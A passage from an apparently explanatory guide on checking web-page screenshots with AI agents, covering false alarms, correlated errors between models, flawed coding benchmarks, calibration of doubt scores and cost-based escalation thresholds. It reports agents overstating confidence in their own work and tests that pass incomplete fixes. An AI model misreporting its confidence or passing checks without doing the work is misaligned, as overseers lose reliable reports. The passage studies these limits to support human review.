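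In the paper's appendix, precision is the share of reports that matched a seeded defect. For Claude Code with Opus 5.5, that was 31.2% of 237 reports. An unmatched report could still be right, because the applications also had faults that were not seeded. Wang and colleagues checked 20 of the unmatched reports and found that 11 described real faults. If those 20 are typical, about 69% of all the reports were right, though a sample that small is consistent with anything from about 55% to 82%.

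### False alarms on clean pages

GUITAR-Bench includes no clean applications, so it yields no false alarm rate. ScreenProof yields one because 607 of the 2,765 phone screenshots in its main test are clean. The others have one seeded fault each. A model saw one screenshot at a time and had to draw a box around anything wrong, and a find counted only if the box fitted the faulty element closely. In the table, general faults are those that would be wrong in any design, such as text that runs off the screen, and style faults are elements that don't match the rest of their page.

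| Model | Clean real screenshots flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% |

Of the five commercial models, Opus 5.5 found the most faults and also flagged the most clean pages. Recall alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a checker, since one that flagged everything would score 100%. ProofJudge, a small model that Sun and colleagues trained for this task, reports a fault only when it is confident. Without that restriction, it flagged 25% of the clean real screenshots and 58% of the clean generated pages.

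Even an accurate checker can produce many false alarms when it judges many elements on each page. Suppose a page has 60 good elements and the checker misjudges each one 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. Reducing the error rate to one in 1,000 elements would bring that chance below 6%.

Recall again varied widely by type of fault. In a separate test of text layout, Gemini 4 Argon found 86% of words broken in the middle but only 17% of labels whose letters touched. In the main test, the five commercial models found between 5% and 19% of icons borrowed from another design system, many of which look normal on the page.

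Seeded faults are useful only if they predict performance on real ones. Sun and colleagues also tested the models on OwlEye, a set of 600 Android screenshots, half of them with display faults. The models ranked in almost the same order by false alarm rate on the real screenshots in both tests (rank correlation 0.91). The correlation was only 0.58 for a score that combines precision and recall. Gemini 4 Argon did much better on OwlEye than on the seeded test. Its OwlEye scores imply that it recognised about 96% of the faulty screens, though it also flagged 28% of the normal ones. So a seeded test is a better guide to which checker will raise more false alarms than to which will find more defects.

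The models in ScreenProof had no baseline and no description of what the page should look like. A checker that is given expectations to test against can do far better. *WebTestPilot* (2026) describes an agent that tests web applications against written requirements. It achieved 96% precision and 96% recall on bugs seeded in four applications. However, Wang and colleagues point out that each of those bugs broke one written requirement. Real defects often break an expectation that nobody wrote down.

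### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Combining the findings of several models did little to reduce misses in GUITAR-Bench. The six models in the simple harness found 53 defects between them, while Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 69 alone. Adding the six models' findings to Claude Code's would have raised its total only to 77, and all seven agents missed the other 18 defects.

If the seven agents had missed defects independently, the chance that all of them missed a given defect would be the product of their individual miss rates, about 5.6%. About five of the 95 defects would then have gone unfound, instead of 18. The gap is partly because some defects are hard for any agent. For example, one "Create" button turned grey whenever there was text in the search box, and no agent in the simple harness ever found a defect of that kind. Adding models cannot fix this, because the same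 defects are hard for all of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the overlap. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated and applied a formula from survey statistics:

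effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many similar models joined the panel, the figure could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagree about some of these sentences, so not every "error" was a plain mistake.

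Other text tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so replacing two weak checkers with two strong ones may increase the overlap.

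Results from text tasks may not carry over exactly to screenshots. Suppose the shop adds a second checker that also misses 27.4% of defects, and passes a page only if both checkers pass it. About three of the 40 weekly defects would get through if the checkers' misses were independent, and 11, as before, if they missed the same ones. GUITAR-Bench suggests the number would be higher than three. Each extra checker also adds its own false alarms.

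### Choosing the better page, and comparing checkers with people

Some studies report that models judge web pages almost as people do. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates websites from a reference design. To compare its sites with those of rival tools, the researchers gave GPT-5 the reference and two screenshots and had it choose the closer match. People who judged 100 of the same comparisons agreed with GPT-5 on 91% of them. Most disagreements were over pairs in which both sites were close to the reference.

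That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5 preferred the InfiniteWeb site in 69% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the rival. A judge who always picked InfiniteWeb would have agreed with GPT-5 about 80% of the time.

Comparing two pages is also much easier than finding the web shop's defects. The judge knows that one of the two pages is the answer, so guessing gets half the cases right. The reference shows what both should look like, and an overall impression is enough, so small mistakes about individual elements tend to cancel out. A checker looking for an unknown fault has to decide what each element should look like and usually conclude that nothing is wrong. A single mistake then produces a false alarm or a missed defect. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how many of the shop's 40 defects GPT-5 would find.

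*XBIDetective* is closer to the shop's task because it compares two screenshots of one site and can report that nothing differs. Its developers, at the University of Alberta and Mozilla, tested it on sites that users had reported for looking wrong in one browser. After training on examples, it reached 79% accuracy, 72% precision and 59% recall, the last two averaged over four levels of severity. The accuracy figure overstates how well it detects differences, because 538 of the 781 sites with usable screenshots looked the same in both browsers, and a tool that always reported "no difference" would have been right on 69% of them. The trained version missed 106 inconsistent sites, 31 of which involved pop-ups, and the untrained version had missed 81 of the same 106.

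These results use human judgement as the standard, but people make mistakes too. Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, gave 16 screenshots of a prototype for children's intensive care wards to four experienced usability inspectors and two chatbots, running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. The share of reports that were wrong ranged from 0% to 14% across the inspectors, and was 17% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT. These are shares of reports, so they cannot be compared with the false alarm rates in ScreenProof. The mistakes also differed in kind, with inspectors reporting missing features they would have liked and chatbots reporting problems that no screenshot can show, such as a lack of feedback after a click.

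The people and chatbots found 127 distinct defects between them. The four inspectors as a group found 57% of these, Gemini 43% and ChatGPT 41%. No single inspector found more than 34 (27%), so each chatbot found more than any one person. The inspectors and Gemini together found 84%. People and models apparently miss different defects, which makes a person a more useful second checker than another model, at least for this kind of work.

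Everyone's recall in that study is too high because the total of 127 leaves out any defect that nobody found. The same method applied to GUITAR-Bench would have counted only the 77 defects that at least one agent found, giving the best agent a recall of 90% instead of 72.6%. Seeding avoids this error because the testers know about every seeded defect, including those nobody finds.

### Tests that involve no screenshots

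Tests written as code can be wrong too. AI developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare models. In each problem, a model tries to fix a fault in a real program, and automated tests check whether the fix works. In 2024, three engineers independently reviewed every problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems, each examined by at least six engineers. Tests in 35.5% of the 138 required details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct ones. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that the problem never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. Tests in a further 18.8% checked for features that the problem did not ask for. OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model did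 not solve them consistently, so the rate in the full set of 500 is probably lower. Even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the full set would be faulty.

Automated tests can also pass incomplete work. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some of the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers marked this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while AI agents doing the same review put it at 4.1%.

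At the shop, even the rule that adds up the checkout total needs seeds of both kinds. One page could leave out the delivery charge, to see whether the test catches the error. Another could correctly show "Free" where the test expects "$0.00", to see whether the test wrongly rejects it. The shop should also write its own seeds and keep them private, because a high score on a public test may partly reflect memory. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the published fix or exact wording for some SWE-bench Verified problems.

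### What a pass or a flag means at the web shop

Suppose the shop's checker has the 72.6% recall of the best agent in GUITAR-Bench and a false alarm rate of 5%. The 5% is an assumption, and an optimistic one by the standards of ScreenProof, although the shop's agent has a baseline to work from. In a week with 40 defective and 1,960 good screenshots:

- The checker flags 29 of the defective screenshots and misses 11.
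- It also flags 98 good ones (5% of 1,960), which makes 127 flags. A flag is right in 29 of 127 cases, or about 23%.
- It passes 1,862 good screenshots and the 11 defective ones. About 0.6% of passes are therefore defective.

Overall, 2% of the screenshots were defective. Those that passed the check were less than a third as likely to be defective as the average screenshot, and those it flagged were more than eleven times as likely. Most flags were still wrong because good screenshots outnumbered defective ones by 49 to 1. Wrongly flagging a small share of the good ones therefore produced more flags than correctly flagging a large share of the defective ones.

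The table shows how the results change with the checker and the number of defects. The 18% false alarm rate is Gemini 4 Argon's on clean real screenshots, and the 2% rate is ProofJudge's on the same kind of screenshots. Both checkers had a recall of about 40% in ScreenProof.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Defects per week | Missed defects | False alarms | Flags that are right | Passes that are defective |
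|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.6% | 5% | 40 | 11 | 98 | 23% | 0.6% |
| 72.6% | 18% | 40 | 11 | 353 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 18% | 40 | 24 | 353 | 4% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 2% | 40 | 24 | 39 | 29% | 1.2% |
| 72.6% | 5% | 10 | 3 | 100 | 7% | 0.1% |

False alarms have the most effect on how reliable a flag is, and recall has the most effect on how reliable a pass is. The first and last rows describe the same checker, but in the last row the developers have made fewer mistakes, so a flag is right only 7% of the time. A team that judged its checker by the share of correct flags would wrongly conclude that the checker had got worse.

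These results are uncertain because the recall figure is. The shop would miss 15 defects a week if recall were 63%, the low end of the interval, and eight if it were 81%, the high end. The share of passes that are defective would fall from 0.8% to 0.4% over the same range. The average also covers pages with very different risks. If the checker finds nearly all broken layouts but few wrong prices, a pass is much weaker evidence that a page is correct when only its prices have changed.

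A person could review all 127 flags in a little over six hours, at a cost of $508. That would clear the 98 good changes, but it would not catch the 11 missed defects, which cost $4,400 when they ship. To find them without reviewing all 1,873 screenshots that passed, the shop needs a way to tell which passes are most likely to be wrong.

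## Getting a usable doubt score from an agent

The web shop needs a doubt score to pick out the 11 defective screenshots among a week's passes. This number ranks cases by how likely the automated verdict is to be wrong. Several methods can produce one, and most take little work. But a score that looks like a probability often doesn't match the actual chance of error, and an agent that overlooks a defect usually reports little doubt.

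### Ranking and calibration

A doubt score ranks well if wrong verdicts tend to score higher than right ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the verdict is right, so that about 90% of verdicts with 90% confidence are correct. To measure calibration error, testers group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of verdicts in its group.

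Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, describe a score that ranks fairly well but is badly calibrated. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained.

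| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60% to 69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70% to 79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80% to 89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% to 99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each conjecture but solved only 10% of them. Its ratings were still somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, but the ratings would have helped someone choose which conjectures to try first.

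Conversely, a well-calibrated score can be useless for choosing which pages to review. If the shop's agent attached 99.4% confidence to every pass, its scores would be almost perfectly calibrated, since 0.6% of its passes are defective, but they would be identical for good and defective pages.

When the number of reviews is fixed, the doubt scores only need to rank cases well. If reviewers have time for 100 pages, the agent sends the 100 with the highest scores. Ranking is also enough if the shop chooses its threshold by testing several on labelled cases. But the scores must be accurate probabilities if the shop wants to weigh the $4 cost of a review against the expected cost of a missed defect, or to forecast how many defects will get through.

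### Recalibrating on labelled cases

Recalibration replaces the agent's stated confidence with the accuracy the shop has measured at that confidence level. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 500 pages, 100 of which have deliberately added defects. The agent passes 380 of the 400 clean pages and 27 of the defective ones, and states its confidence in each pass.

| Stated confidence | Clean pages passed | Defective pages passed | Passes that are right in the test | Passes that are right in an ordinary week |
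|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more (average 97%) | 243 | 7 | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| 85% to 94% (average 90%) | 101 | 9 | 91.8% | 99.3% |
| Below 85% (average 78%) | 36 | 11 | 76.6% | 97.6% |

In the test, the agent looks almost perfectly calibrated. In an ordinary week, its doubt scores are about ten times too high, because 20% of the test pages were defective and only 2% of the real ones are. To correct this, the shop multiplies the number of clean pages by 4.9 (1,960 instead of 400) and the number of defective ones by 0.4 (40 instead of 100). In the lowest band, that gives about 176 clean pages and 4.4 defective ones, so 2.4% of those passes are wrong instead of 23%.

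The correction assumes that real defects cause as much doubt as seeded ones. The estimates are also imprecise because the top band has only seven defective pages, so the share of wrong passes there in an ordinary week could be from 0.1% to 0.5%. The shop could label real passes instead, but labeling a week's worth would cost nearly $7,500 and turn up about 11 defects.

With more data, the shop can fit a curve instead of using bands. Platt scaling turns a score s into the probability 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), with a and b chosen to fit the labelled cases. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Neither method reverses the order of any two cases, so neither can fix a poor ranking.

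Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found this limit in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where they asked coding agents how likely a finished patch was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, and 35% of the patches were correct. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the recalibrated estimates must have stayed close to 35% for most patches, whether or not they were correct.

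A recalibrated score can also fail on inputs unlike those used to fit it. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, rescaled a small model's confidence using clean photographs, then applied the same rescaling to damaged ones. Calibration improved for most kinds of damage, but on very dark photographs the calibration error rose from 0.65 to 0.76.

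### Asking the agent how confident it is

The easiest way to get a doubt score is to ask the agent for one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) adds to each question a request for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 50 means a coin flip. This takes a few extra words of output and works with any model.

How reliable an agent's stated confidence is depends on the model. In that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence tracked its accuracy closely, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was about equally accurate whatever confidence it stated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the results of a quiz given to several models on charts shown as images. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97% of the answers right and Gemini-3.1-Pro got 84%.

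Newer models seem to be better calibrated, at least on short visual questions. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models tested in June and July 2026. Most of the June models were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while gpt-5.6-sol, tested in July, had a gap of only 0.1 points between its average confidence and its accuracy. It still made some mistakes with high confidence, which an average may not show.

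Longer tasks are harder to judge. All three agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident about their patches, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.58. Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving a number raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but did not improve it for GPT-5.2-Codex. With 100 tasks, none of these changes was statistically significant, and the extra step raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. All three models are now out of date. The shop could cheaply try the same approach by having its agent list what might be wrong with a page before stating a confidence.

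Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent at each step with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole task later succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average and stating 100% earns 0.70. In simulated household tasks, training with rewards of this kind cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

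The trained agent mostly learned which tasks were hard and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a separate test on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length ranked steps at least as well as the trained confidence did in two of three environments. A score could mislead a web shop in the same way if it were high for every checkout page and no higher for the broken ones.

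### Token probabilities

A language model writes in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. If the model gives "pass" a probability of 0.97 and "fail" 0.03, the doubt score is 0.03. The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, so the score requires no extra computation.

For small models, average token probability can be a much better doubt score than stated confidence. Ferdous tested Qwen2-VL-2B on photographs of food with six kinds of damage, such as blur and compression. The model's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition and usually ranked errors no better than chance. Its average token probability had an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions. But on very dark photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22% while average token probability fell by less than 0.06. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before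 giving the picture to the model. At the shop, a simple program could reject screenshots that are blank or half loaded.

For a page check, the shop also has to use the probability of the verdict itself, not an average over everything the agent writes. An agent's output includes a lot of predictable formatting, and *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that averaging over the whole output dilutes the uncertainty about the few tokens that matter, such as the position of a click.

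Reasoning can reverse the relationship between a model's answer probability and its accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability pointed to a correct answer with reasoning off, but to an error with it on. A likely explanation is that after a long argument, the final answer follows almost automatically, even if the argument is unsound.

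Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared 27 doubt scores for clicks by four open models, but could compute only eight for three closed ones. No score was best everywhere. The scores ranked similarly across the open models and their test sets (average rank correlation 0.71), but this ranking hardly matched the one for the closed models (0.08). A shop that uses a closed model should therefore compare the available scores on its own pages.

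### Disagreement between repeated runs

Another way to measure doubt is to run the same check several times with some randomness and see how often the verdict changes. If three runs in ten return "fail" and seven return "pass", the doubt about the pass is 0.3. *SafeGround* (2026) does this for clicks, sampling ten for each instruction and measuring how widely they scatter over the screen. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) puts the computation needed at roughly ten times the normal amount. The web shop would have to run 20,000 judgements a week instead of 2,000, unless it repeated only the checks that another score had marked as doubtful.

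Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't expose a mistake it makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, defined as a wrong answer whose meaning is the same in all 15 further samples. According to Althoubi's summary of the paper, a standard disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent ones.

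Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on, in all ten comparisons. For a 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Models with reasoning also made fewer errors, but agreement between their runs is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears.

### Training a separate model to predict errors

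Each of these numbers carries some information, so a separate model can combine them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks a rule and passes doubtful cases to a human moderator.

The language model answers with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for inconclusive evidence and 3 for an inconclusive definition. The predictor then uses three groups of features:

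- Token probabilities for the answer, including the highest one, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, which is large when the probability is spread over several answers.
- The model's stated confidence, both as a number and as one of five levels from very low to very high.
- Flags for the two inconclusive answers.

A ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, learns from labelled cases how these features relate to errors. Platt scaling or isotonic regression then turns its output into a probability. Bachar and colleagues trained the regression on about 3,500 text cases and 800 videos. They left out features from the model's written-out reasoning because that reasoning had inflated its confidence.

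The two flags call for different responses. If the evidence is inconclusive, for example because a transcript is missing, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the definition is inconclusive, the moderation policy has a gap, and someone needs to rewrite it. At the web shop, a price hidden behind a pop-up would make the evidence inconclusive. A sale badge covering part of a product photo would reveal a policy gap if there were no rule on whether that is allowed. Fewer than 5% of the video cases got either flag.

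The table shows the expected cost of errors and reviews on the test cases for some of the models, all now superseded. "Best single score" means whichever of three simple scores based on token probabilities had the lowest expected cost.

| Model and task | Trust every verdict | Best single score | Trained predictor | Share escalated by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, text | $127 | $132 | $38 | 16% |
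| gpt-4o, text | $127 | $74 | $51 | 17% |
| gpt-4o-mini, video | $42 | $37 | $22 | 27% |
| gpt-4o, video | $42 | $40 | $29 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, video | $42 | $80 | $45 | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B, video | $42 | $47 | $47 | 15% |

On text, the predictor was 29% to 71% cheaper than the best single score for all seven models. On video, it beat the best single score for six of nine models, but trusting every verdict would have been cheaper for two of the nine. The video results are the better guide to what the shop could expect, because visual cases are closer to its work.

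The savings also depend on how much a review costs relative to an undetected error. In this study a review cost 64% as much, so unnecessary reviews were expensive. At the web shop a review costs 1% as much as a missed defect, so the study's savings percentages don't apply there, although the same method can be used.

### LEASH: doubt about the task and about each step

An agent using a computer can go wrong at any of dozens of steps, while a moderation model gives only one answer. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) computes one score when the task arrives and another after each action. The first is meant to catch tasks that are ambiguous or beyond the agent, and the second to catch a run that is starting to fail.

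Both scores come from hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text and images. The researchers first run the agent on a set of practice tasks and save its hidden states along with the outcomes. A new hidden state h then gets the score

u(h) = d²(h, successes) − d²(h, failures),

where d is the distance to the average saved state of each kind, adjusted for how much the numbers normally vary together. The score is high when the new state looks more like past failures than past successes. Saving more practice tasks helps. With one of the agents, going from 40 to 99 tasks raised the AUROC of the first score from 0.70 to 0.77.

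LEASH was designed to save money on computation, and it escalates to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, rather than to a person. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop, the small open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 37.4% of tasks alone. When LEASH handed over 64% of tasks, the success rate was 73.7% at $0.41 per task. Using Opus 5 throughout gave 72.9% at $0.51 per task, and handing over the same share of tasks at random gave 61.7%.

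That 12-point lead over random escalation is only partly due to the doubt scores. LEASH also uses the small model to monitor Opus 5 after the handover, and Opus 5 has to reconsider its next action when the small model's doubt is high. Without this monitoring, the success rate was 67.9%, so it accounts for nearly half of the lead.

The scores are modest. For the two agents with published figures for both scores, the AUROC was 0.75 and 0.60 at the start of a task and 0.61 and 0.58 during it. The scores were still useful because LEASH uses only their ranking, setting each threshold to hand over a chosen share of tasks rather than treating the score as a probability of failure.

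A team that wants to escalate to people would have to do more than replace the stronger model with a human reviewer. The first score measures how closely a task resembles ones that failed, so it cannot distinguish an unclear request from a clear but difficult one. A stronger model can help with the difficult task, but it may be no better at working out what someone meant by a "less prominent" banner. The method also requires access to hidden states, so the agent that does the scoring cannot be a closed model.

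### Checking that an action had its visible effect

Evidence for doubt can come from the screen as well as from the model's internal numbers. If the agent clicks "Add to basket" and the basket still shows zero items, something has gone wrong, however confident the agent was. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriGUI, a system that builds this check into every step. With each action, the agent writes down what should change on the screen. At the next step, it compares the new screen with that prediction and records either "success" or "no change". After "no change", it looks for the cause and tries something else.

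To train the agent, the researchers made artificial failures by pairing an unchanged screen with a history in which the action had supposedly happened. The agent earned 1 point for a correct judgement, lost 0.5 points for reporting a failure when the action had worked, and lost 2 points for reporting success when nothing had changed. The smaller of two versions chose a correct recovery action in 51.1% of simulated failures, up from 35.0% before training, and repeated the failed action in 24.3%, down from 30.0%. Each step took about 75% longer than with the original model, but whole tasks took only 26% longer.

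The model still didn't recover correctly from nearly half of the failures. Both the training and this test covered only failures that leave the screen unchanged, not errors such as a click that opens the wrong page. The larger version also beat comparable open models in live tests, where failures are more varied, but it completed only 25.1% of the tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of real phone apps.

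In software testing, a button that does nothing may be the defect the agent is looking for. If the agent finds another way to fill the basket, it recovers from the failure but hides the fault. The shop's agent should therefore record every action that doesn't have its expected effect, even if a later attempt works. If it never gets an item into the basket, it should mark the checkout page "cannot verify".

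### Errors that cause no doubt

All of these scores can miss a defect that the model does not see. If a price is cut off and the model reads it as complete, its stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated runs may all point to a pass. Models often miss visible defects in interface checks. In GUITAR-Bench, agents failed to report some defects that were on screen. In the ScreenProof tests by Sun and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon scored only 0.37 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted the confident errors of a model that answers questions about images, the largest group came from visual details that the model had misread or invented.

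In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for its answer changed. Across six open models and three sets of questions, the blur made almost no difference in 40% to 97% of cases. Information about the blur had often reached the model even so. On a sample of these cases, a simple classifier that read the output of each model's image-processing component detected the blur 72% to 79% of the time, but the model's answer changed in only 2% to 11%.

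The models also tended to ignore the same pictures. In six examples, three models all gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99, and blurring the relevant area barely changed that probability. Adding a second model or averaging the models' confidence would not have raised any doubt about those answers.

The shop could adapt Zhang's method by blurring the price on a page that the agent has passed and asking it again whether the price is correct and fully visible. If the agent still passes the page, its verdict didn't depend on the price. This takes one extra judgement per area, so it makes sense mainly for prices, totals and payment buttons. It doesn't replace confidence in general. In Zhang's tests, plain token probability was the best signal in 10 of 18 combinations of model and question set, and a mixture of signals was best in most of the other eight. On one set, Qwen3-VL made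 fewer errors on the pictures where blurring had the least effect.

A doubt score finds only the cases where the agent reports doubt, so the shop should use its seeded defects to measure what share of the agent's errors fall among them. In the recalibration example, the agent stated a confidence of 95% or more on 7 of the 27 defects it missed. Reviewing every item it passed with lower confidence would still miss those seven, and fitting a better calibration curve to the same scores would not make them more likely to be reviewed.

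## Setting the escalation threshold from costs

A doubt score ranks the web shop's pages from safest to riskiest. The agent needs a threshold above which it sends pages to a reviewer instead of passing them. The right threshold depends on how much a review costs and how much a mistake costs.

### The basic rule

Suppose an agent has reached a verdict that has a probability p of being right. If it acts on the verdict, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so an error that costs E adds (1 − p)E to the bill on average. A review costs R however the case turns out. If the reviewer is always right, escalating is cheaper when

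R < (1 − p)E, or equivalently p < 1 − R/E.

An agent should ask for a review when its confidence is below a threshold of 1 minus the review cost divided by the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. At 70% confidence, acting costs an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times as much as a review, so the agent should ask. At 80%, acting costs 0.8 times as much, so the agent should act. If an error costs no more than a review, the agent should never ask.

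The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a program that cannot tell a 3 from an 8 may decline to choose. C. K. Chow described the best way to decline in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In Chow's model, as described in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the program should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the agent's confidence has to be accurate only near the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, for example, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

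Some tests of language models now use the same rule for scoring. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes a scheme with a stated threshold t, in which a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). An abstention therefore scores 1 point less than a correct answer, while a wrong answer scores 4 points less at a threshold of 0.75 and 10 points less at 0.9.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent's confidence is calibrated. An agent that overstates its confidence by a fixed amount in effect uses a lower threshold. If the threshold is 75% and the agent overstates its confidence by ten points, it will act on verdicts with only a 65% chance of being right. Small biases matter more when errors are serious. At a threshold of 99%, an agent that overstates its confidence by one point accepts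 a 2% risk of error instead of 1%.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer is right with probability q, escalating costs R plus an average of (1 − q)E for the reviewer's own errors. The agent should escalate when

R + (1 − q)E < (1 − p)E, or equivalently p < q − R/E.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for an agent that has finished its work. If a review costs a quarter as much as an error, the threshold is 75% with a reviewer who is always right and 65% with one who is right 90% of the time. Escalation is worthwhile only when q − p, the reviewer's probability of being right minus the agent's, exceeds R/E, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

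The q in the formula should be the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the agent would escalate, which are usually harder than average. Shaikh tested a small coding model that could hand tasks to a larger one. The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 55.7% of those the small one had failed. A human reviewer's accuracy may drop similarly, though perhaps less when the agent lacked a fact that the reviewer knows.

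A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the reviewer makes. A missed defect costs the shop ten times as much as a wrongly blocked change, so the calculation has to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

### Two kinds of error and two bounds

Let d be the chance that a page has a defect. Passing the page costs $400 × d on average, because any defect ships. Blocking it costs $40 × (1 − d) on average, because the change may have been good. A review by someone who never makes mistakes costs $4.

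Without a reviewer, the shop would use one cut-off, the chance of a defect at which passing and blocking a page have the same expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this cut-off as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs, which is 40/440, or 9.1%. The shop would block any page with a higher chance of a defect.

A reviewer splits this cut-off into two bounds:

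- Passing is cheaper than a review if 400d < 4, so d < 1%.
- Blocking is cheaper than a review if 40(1 − d) < 4, so d > 90%.

The agent passes a page when the probability of a defect is below 1%, blocks it when the probability is above 90%, and otherwise sends it to the reviewer. Both bounds come from applying the basic rule to each verdict. A pass needs 99% confidence because a missed defect costs as much as 100 reviews, and a block needs 90% because a wrong block costs as much as ten.

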